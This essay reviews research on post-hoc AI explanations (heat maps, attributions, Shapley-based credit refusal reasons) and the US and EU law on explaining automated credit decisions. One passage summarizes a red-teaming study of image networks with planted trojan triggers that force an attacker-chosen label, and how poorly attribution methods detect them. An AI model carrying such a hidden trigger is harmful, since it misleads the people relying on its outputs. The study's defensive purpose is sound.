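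To attribute an output to input words, Steerling-8B still relies on integrated gradients, with the mask symbol as the reference. Training covers the two ends of the path from the mask to the real word but not the blends in between, although Madsen and colleagues write that the path passes through states the model was trained on. A lender that used such a model to assess applicants' letters could calculate exactly how much a concept such as "missed payments" added to the logit for "refuse". To find the sentence that activated the concept, the lender would still need an approximate method, or could mask each sentence in turn and run the model again.

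## Whether highlights help people make better decisions

Even an exact attribution can fail to help the person reading it. People use highlights to decide whether to follow a model's advice, to find faults in the model, and to predict what it will do with a new input. A highlight that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another, so the evidence for each needs to be considered separately.

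### Following a model's advice

A good explanation would make a doctor more likely to accept an AI's suggested diagnosis when it is correct and to reject it when it is wrong.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested both effects in a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 hospital clinicians used case descriptions to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, each clinician read nine cases. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and the other 231 to see only the predictions.

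The researchers had deliberately trained some of the models to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps over the chest X-ray, and for biased models they highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density. Without AI, about 73% of the diagnoses were right. With it, accuracy changed by these percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
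|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The figure of −9.1 comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the field by more than 40 researchers, which cites it as evidence that the stakes of relying on explanations are high. But accuracy fell further without heat maps, so the experiment shows that the maps were at most a small help, not that they misled anyone. It also shows that clinicians with a biased model did much worse than clinicians with no model, even when the map showed the bias.

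Most of the benefit in other studies also came from the model's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map raised it to 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured the effects of correct and wrong advice separately. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the model was right about ten of them. One group saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. The other groups also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar pictures with the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language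 model. Their accuracy changed by these percentage points:

| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people follow the model more whether it was right or wrong, while the heat maps made almost no difference in either case. All four groups improved overall, but only because the model was right five times out of six. If people had reacted the same way to a worse model, the heat-map group would have gained nothing once the model's accuracy fell to about 62%.

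In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wide range of skin conditions from photographs. Without the model, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the model's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7, though the difference between the two could also be due to chance. Heat maps and written explanations significantly raised the physicians' confidence, but the prediction alone did not.

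Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise protects against a model's mistakes, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. Jabbour's clinicians started at 73%, and their accuracy fell considerably. Better evidence for the role of expertise is that 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians, deferred to the model more.

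The most encouraging result for explanations comes from a study of specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues found that the same 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately when they saw explanations as well as predictions than when they saw predictions alone. The gain didn't depend on their experience. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), had found that such explanations raised trust and confidence but didn't significantly improve accuracy. These systems were designed to give precisely located explanations in dermatologists' own terms, so the explanations gave more information than an ordinary heat map.

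### Annotations on brain scans and tissue images

Visual annotations also seemed to help in a study of brain scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with a model's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations. Ignoring correct advice reduced accuracy more than following wrong advice did, and the annotations made people less likely to ignore correct advice.

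*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The model was right about 80% of the scans. When it was right, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, which would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 88%. This compares annotated advice with no AI, so the prediction, rather than the annotations, may account for much of the gain.

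It is also unclear whether the annotations explained the model. Gaube and colleagues call them "annotations" in their abstract and Yesil calls them overlays, terms that could mean either attributions or outlines of the suspected bleed. An outline would help a doctor find the place to check, but it would be part of the model's answer and wouldn't show how the model reached it. The study is therefore good evidence that pointing to the suspected problem helps, but it is unclear whether it supports attribution.

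*AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes a study of cancer in lymph nodes that compared four attribution methods with 2,847 annotations by pathologists, but didn't test anyone's decisions. Grad-CAM++ matched the annotations best. On average, its map and the annotation shared 52% of the area that either covered. SHAP scored highest on a measure of faithfulness, so a hospital that chose the map its pathologists found most natural would have passed over the most faithful one. In the breast MRI study too, maps that covered the lesion differed widely in faithfulness. Yesil Science notes that practising pathologists still need to try the maps before anyone can say whether they help.

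### Finding a model's faults

The snow behind the wolves and the tag on the horse photographs were easy to recognize once a map highlighted them. Developers also need to find less obvious faults that they have no reason to suspect.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artefacts to training pictures and confirmed that the networks came to rely on them. They then measured whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who didn't know which artefact to look for. They tested attributions, explanations based on human concepts, and explanations that rank the training examples by their influence.

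None of the three kinds was effective, and they were least effective for artefacts such as a blurred background, which doesn't appear as a distinct object. If a map highlights the background, a developer may conclude that the network uses the scenery and never think of the blur. Attributions also sometimes indicated that a network relied on an artefact when it didn't, a problem that later appeared in the watermark experiments.

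*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested 16 attribution methods using 12 deliberately planted faults, called trojans, of three types. A network with a trojan behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the picture, and then gives a label the attacker chose. The researchers checked whether the methods highlighted the triggers.

The highlighting methods did poorly even though the researchers gave them pictures that contained the triggers. This was a generous test, because a developer who had such a picture could already see the network mislabel it. Seven other methods generated new pictures designed to produce a chosen label, in the hope that the trigger would appear in them. They found trojans more successfully and with less help, but still left much room for improvement.

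*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score how well any kind of explanation reveals an unknown spurious feature, and argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective. Studies of this kind can compare explanations from networks that use the feature with those from networks that don't, but a developer with a single network can't make that comparison.

Even when a highlight looks wrong to an expert, the cause can be hard to identify. Afroogh and colleagues describe a language model that read requests for brain imaging and chose the scanning protocol. Deleting the words highlighted by integrated gradients made the model much less accurate, which showed that those words affected its output. But experts found that the highlights often missed the clinically decisive words and emphasized generic ones. The model may have been relying on poor clues, or the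 highlights may have shown only some of the clues it used. The deletion test couldn't tell which, so the developers would have had to debug the explanation as well as the model.

### Predicting the next decision

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its decisions. In a forward simulation test, people first see a model's decisions with explanations. They then get new inputs and explanations, and predict what the model decided.

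In 2022, Colin and colleagues tested how well people could predict a model's behavior using saliency maps on several image tasks. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test found no clear link between a method's faithfulness scores and how well people predicted the model. On some datasets, people did worse with the more faithful maps, possibly because those maps were more complex.

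The maps in that study also looked different from one method to another, and people could use their own knowledge of the pictures. Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by showing 200 people a series of wavy lines. A short stretch of each line contained an added peak if the AI labelled the line A, or an added valley if the AI labelled it B. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heat map to know which stretch mattered.

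The "AI" was just this rule, which allowed the researchers to control exactly how accurate the maps were. One group saw maps that highlighted the right stretch. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of it. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the label of 20 more:

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average share of correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
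|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guesses would be correct 50% of the time. Accuracy clearly dropped between full overlap and 70% overlap, but the experiment was too small to show whether 85% was worse than 100%. Below 70%, making the map worse had little further effect. Slightly improving a method's faithfulness score may therefore not help anyone, depending on the starting score.

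Perfect maps didn't guarantee understanding either. In the group that had them, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many others did little better than guess. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. When the researchers asked what the AI was using, some people across the four groups described only the coloured areas.

Every group in the experiment had a heat map, so the results don't show whether an inaccurate map is worse than none.

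### Where, but not what

A heat map shows which stretch of a wavy line influenced the AI, but not how the AI used it. Suppose a second AI follows the opposite rule and labels a line A if the stretch contains a valley. The correct heat map would be the same for both AIs on every line, yet they would always give opposite answers. People could learn which AI they were dealing with only from the feedback during practice.

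Highlights on photographs have the same problem. A highlight on a mole doesn't show whether the model responded to its colour, border or size. In Jabbour's study, a highlight on the bones of an elderly patient could show that the model was using the wrong part of the image, but the clinician had to work out that low bone density was a sign of age. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who has found a lesion in a mammogram and has to decide whether to order a biopsy. A good saliency map highlights the lesion she has already found.

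A list of loan factors is more informative, because "high utilization" gives the factor and its value. But the list doesn't show how the factors combine, so the same list can fit the "both" and "either" versions.

One way to show what the model responded to in a picture is to alter the picture until the model changes its answer. The review of medical imaging describes a study in which 118 people saw either pictures altered this way or highlights made by LIME or relevance propagation. Those who saw the altered pictures scored significantly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, although the participants weren't medical experts.

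Without such help, people tend to assume that the model relied on whatever they would have considered important, which Afroogh and colleagues describe as confirmation bias. An unfaithful map can be convincing for the same reason. If it highlights the mole, a doctor can think of a sensible reason for the highlight, even if the method would highlight the mole for any network.

The mere presence of an explanation can increase trust too. Afroogh and colleagues cite one study in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence without judging what each one said. In another, explanations with no useful information earned about as much trust as real ones. Similarly, Baer and colleagues found that 59% of people shown perfect maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and so did 37% of those shown the worst maps, even though their predictions were close to guesses. A developer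 who evaluates highlights by asking users whether the highlights help could easily keep a method that doesn't work.

### Experts who test their hypotheses

Defenders of highlighting can accept most of these results and still argue that highlights are useful to experts. An expert already has some idea of what the model might be doing, and can use a map to question that idea or form a new one, then test it without relying on the map. For example, the researchers who found the horse tag pasted it onto a picture of a car. If such tests are quick, a map that is often wrong can still save time.

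Xu and colleagues similarly say that a lay person uses an explanation to form a belief, while a physician uses it to check a diagnosis against their own medical knowledge.

This defence is stronger for developers than for doctors. A developer can edit a picture and run the model again, so a wrong hypothesis wastes only a few minutes. A doctor with a patient waiting usually can't do this. Jabbour's participants were trained clinicians with their own ideas about each case, and biased predictions still made them much less accurate. The defence also works only for faults that the map reveals. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that maps reveal little about features nobody already suspects, and people can't test a hypothesis they haven't thought of.

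Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that, despite extensive research, post-hoc explanations have had limited practical impact on developers, domain experts and decision-makers.

### Checking the output instead

Afroogh and colleagues want developers to stop using post-hoc explanations to win the trust of a model's users. They propose four things in their place:

- **Interactive AI:** Experts in the relevant field help to build a system, test its outputs and certify it. Everyone else relies on those experts, as patients do when they take acetaminophen (paracetamol), a drug whose mechanism is still not fully understood.
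- **AI epistemology:** Researchers work out when a model's output counts as scientific knowledge and how to test it.
- **User-sensible AI:** Systems adapt to their audience, usually through a professional such as a doctor or a child-development specialist who passes on verified results.
- **Model-centred interpretability:** Developers keep tools such as LIME, SHAP and gradients for studying and debugging models, but don't present the results as explanations of events in the world.

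The last proposal gives the defenders most of what they ask for. The disagreement is mainly about doctors, borrowers and other people who have to act on a model's output.

Part of the case against explanations for these users is a logical argument from Afroogh and colleagues. They argue that if an explanation matches the model completely, the model was never opaque and needed no separate explanation. If it doesn't, a further explanation has to show how the two are related, and so on without end. The second half doesn't follow because, as in the reply to Rudin, an explanation can be accurate about one part of what a model does, and running the model can confirm it without a further explanation.

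Their practical argument is stronger, because someone who tested Jabbour's biased model on patients over 80 with heart failure would have found the fault without a heat map. But the tester would have to think of checking that group. A certificate also describes how a system performs across many patients, and a doctor still has to decide whether to trust its output for a particular patient. Jabbour's results are discouraging for safeguards that rely on an expert checking each output, because the clinicians in her study had that role.

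Afroogh and colleagues also recommend making users think before they accept advice, for example by asking them why it might be wrong. Xu and colleagues tested a related idea by having some participants make their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. In most conditions, fewer of these participants followed the model when it was wrong, although among lay people this difference could have been chance. Their final accuracy was no better than that of participants who saw the model's advice first.

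## Highlighted factors as legal reasons for a decision

When an American lender refuses a loan, federal law entitles the applicant to the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues trace this duty to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and describe two purposes. It makes lenders less likely to discriminate, and it helps applicants improve their credit or correct errors in their files. The reasons therefore have to be accurate about the lender's model and useful to an applicant who will never see it.

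### What American lenders must disclose

The detailed rules are in Regulation B and its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, is responsible for both. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her she has a right to them.

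The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", whether or not those factors really cause default. A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the notice has to include it, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

The rules don't require a specific number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. A notice also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

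Lenders can also choose whether to select the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed or among all applicants. The two methods can rank the reasons differently. Suppose a delinquency lowers a score by 3 points and inquiries lower it by 2.5, and the applicant has both. If 10% of all applicants have each, the applicant is 2.7 points worse than average on delinquency and 2.25 worse on inquiries, so delinquency comes first. If 40% of those who only just passed have a delinquency and 10% have inquiries, the gaps are 1.8 and 2.25, so inquiries come first.

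Both methods assume each factor has its own points. They don't specify how to treat a penalty that two factors cause together, as in the "both" version of the loan example.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued circulars confirming that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew them on 12 May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents. It gave general reasons in its notice in the Federal Register (2025): it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and the guidance was generally not binding. It did not argue in the notice that lenders with complex models are allowed to give less accurate reasons.

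The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself in a rule of 22 April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The rule kept the duty to give reasons. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, lists refusal notices among the unchanged parts in its article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. But the rule changed how applicants can use the reasons. If a notice names a factor that looks neutral but mostly disadvantages one group, the applicant can no longer base a claim on this under Regulation B, though they may be able to under state law or, for mortgages, the Fair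 Housing Act.

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and opponents are challenging it in court. One case was already pending in Washington when two more organizations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a way to choose the reasons when a model's factors interact. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. It has four steps:

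1. Group features that measure nearly the same thing into factors.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference among the factors, always switching the features in a group together.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

They demonstrated it on simulated credit card applications with ten features. Their model, a neural network, refused anyone whose predicted probability of default was above 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted probability of 85.8%. Without grouping, three overlapping measures of late payment got 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6% of the difference, and the age of her oldest credit account got 26.5%. A notice with four reasons would have listed late payment three times. With grouping, late payment got 75.7% and credit age 30.2%. These add up to more than 100%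 because other factors, mainly her balances, had negative shares.

Grouping inputs also makes the reasons less specific. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, treat an applicant's credit limit, balance and utilization as one factor, because changing one alone would create an impossible file. They point out that a large share for this factor doesn't show whether the notice should name a high balance, a low limit or high utilization. Sudjianto also helped develop the Wells Fargo procedure.

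Nair and colleagues also require that the model's predicted risk never fall as a factor increases if experts expect that factor to raise risk. Otherwise, an applicant could receive an accurate notice with a reason that makes no sense, such as having missed too few payments.

### Which notice is accurate?

In the "both" version of the loan example, with a reference applicant who has no adverse factors, a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilization alone would lower the score more. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the utilization entry is a mistake, this notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. With the refusal limit at 6 points, as before, correcting that entry would get her the loan.

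The lender has a reasonable defence. Delinquency and inquiries count against her whatever else is in her file, while a short history takes no points off by itself. Ranking factors by the effect of removing them would count the four joint points twice. The regulation requires the principal reasons, not advice, so a lender can treat the factors with the largest shares of the difference as those reasons.

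A notice based on removal effects would not always be better. In the "either" version, the removal effects of history and utilization are both 0, so the notice would leave out both factors. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes count against the Shapley ranking here but don't supply a rule to replace it. The lender in this small example could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, but real models usually have more factors than a useful notice can list.

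Much of the conflict comes from the choice of reference. These are the shares in the "both" version for four profiles that the lender would approve:

| Adverse factors in the reference | Its score | History | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| History, utilization | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
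| History, delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With either of the references closest to the limit, the same procedure names the factors that would get her the loan.

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the approval limit. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one of the CFPB's two accepted methods uses applicants who only just passed. Nair and colleagues allow this choice, but the reference in their demonstration had a 1.6% probability of default, far below the 25% limit.

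Another applicant in the demonstration had a probability of 29.4% and missed approval by about 0.22 on the log-odds scale. The procedure divided a difference of 3.24 among the factors, about 93% of which was more than she needed for approval. Credit age got the largest share, 59.4%, but she can't change that quickly. Inquiries got 36.2%, or 1.17 points, so reducing them to the reference level would probably have been enough for approval.

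A reference near the limit has drawbacks too. Comparing the applicant with people who have the same weakness removes that weakness from the explanation. In the last two rows of the table, delinquency gets 0 although it adds 3 points to the applicant's score. A lender that omitted delinquency would have to argue that it wasn't a principal reason.

Many profiles can also be near the limit. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a simulated applicant with a recent serious delinquency and 53% utilization. When they compared her with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, delinquency was the leading factor. When they compared her with narrow passers whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who averaged 27% utilization, revolving credit became the leading factor. Her file and the model were the same both times, and the Shapley formula does not favour either comparison group.

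Each notice is accurate for the comparison it uses. A comparison near the limit at which an applicant was refused is more useful to her, but she can interpret it only if the lender tells her which comparison it used. Even then, the leading reason may change when the lender retrains the model, as Caraker and colleagues warn.

### The European right to an explanation

In the leading European case, an Austrian operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions like this one.

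On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that CK could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as the data-protection blog datenschutz-notizen quotes the judgment. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

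Under the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

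An attribution alone is unlikely to meet this standard. The shares (2, 2, 3, 2.5) fit the "both" version and the "either" version, so the applicant can't tell from them which principle the lender applied. One more sentence would fix this: "A short history and high utilization count against you only when they occur together."

The AI Act is one of two newer laws that add to the GDPR. Its Article 86 covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. People significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organization that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also covers decisions in which a member of staff used the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right was to start on 2 August 2026. In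 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, which could affect this right too.

The 2023 consumer credit directive requires member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing to assess an applicant, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. She can also give her own view and ask for a review by a person.

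### Telling applicants what would have changed the decision

The Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual statement, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision (for example, "with this income you would have been approved"). In the "both" version, the lender could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if her utilization had been low. That statement would be false in the "either" version, so counterfactual statements can distinguish the two versions even though their Shapley values are the same.

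But there are usually several true statements to choose from. Nair and colleagues consider using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant as the reference, which would show her the smallest change she needs. "Nearest" depends on how the lender weighs a month of credit history against a percentage point of utilization. A lender could consider only the factors the applicant can change, but these differ from person to person. Nair and colleagues also note that the approval limit is estimated from data, and that a different reference for every applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

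A counterfactual statement also doesn't guarantee future approval, since the applicant's other circumstances or the lender's model may have changed by the time she pays down her cards. It can also leave out a factor that counted heavily against her. "With low utilization you would have been approved" is true in the "both" version, but it doesn't mention the delinquency, which added 3 points. Under American law, a lender can't omit a principal reason just because some other change would have been enough for approval.

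Neither kind of explanation covers everything that these laws require:

| Law | What the applicant can ask for | What an attribution leaves out | What a counterfactual statement leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons, from the factors actually scored | Which comparison and how many factors make a reason "principal" | Principal reasons outside the suggested change |
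| GDPR | The procedure and principles applied to her data | How the factors combine | Most of the procedure, though the Court suggested this might be acceptable |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | What staff and other rules contributed | What staff and other rules contributed |
| Consumer credit directive | The logic and risks of the assessment, and a human review | The risks and the review | The risks and the review |

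A lender could meet more of these demands by combining the two. For the applicant in the "both" version, it could list all four factors, explain that history and utilization count only together, and add that correcting either would have led to approval.

### When the lender has an interest in the answer

All of this assumes the lender wants to give the most helpful explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that the law can't rely on that assumption. A developer looking for a fault in her own model gains nothing by misleading herself, but a lender may want its refusal to stand, while the applicant may want grounds to challenge it.

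Bordt and colleagues argue that this conflict matters because post-hoc explanations are ambiguous. A realistic model allows many different explanations of one decision, depending on the method and its settings, and there is no correct explanation to compare them with. A lender can therefore give the explanation that suits it best without making a false statement about its model. Explanations can also be manipulated. The applicant can't check the explanation she receives because she has no access to the model. A regulator with access could check it, but could also test the model directly, so it wouldn't need the lender's explanation. They conclude that these methods can't achieve the transparency the law is meant to provide, and that other mechanisms would often serve its aims better.

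The Wells Fargo procedure illustrates how the ambiguity remains even when everyone acts in good faith. The lender chooses the grouping, the reference and the number of reasons, and the table of references shows that changing just one of these choices can replace every reason in the notice.

Regulators could remove many of these choices by requiring a reference near the limit, fixing the grouping in advance and making lenders state both in the notice. Lenders would then have less room to choose a convenient explanation. But the prescribed explanation still wouldn't be the only reasonable one, and the applicant would still have to trust that the lender had followed the rules.

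Another reply is that outsiders can check some explanations. A court or regulator could test the statement "With low utilization you would have been approved" by running the lender's model on the corrected file. Bordt and colleagues are right that someone with this access could investigate without an explanation. But a regulator can't investigate every refusal, and a specific statement gives the applicant something to dispute and the regulator somewhere to start. Checking protects the applicant against false statements, though not against true ones that leave out what matters most.

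The interests of lenders and applicants also partly overlap. A lender loses business when an error in a credit file makes it refuse someone who would have repaid, so it has a reason to help the applicant find the error. This argument doesn't apply to discrimination, which the lender may have the most reason to hide.

For those cases, the law relies on penalties for inaccurate reasons, which deter lenders only if someone compares the notices with the models. When the CFPB withdrew its circulars, it announced that it would limit its enforcement to areas where the law requires it to act, and pointed to the states and other federal agencies that share its powers. American applicants therefore depend more on those authorities to check whether the reasons in a notice are the real ones.
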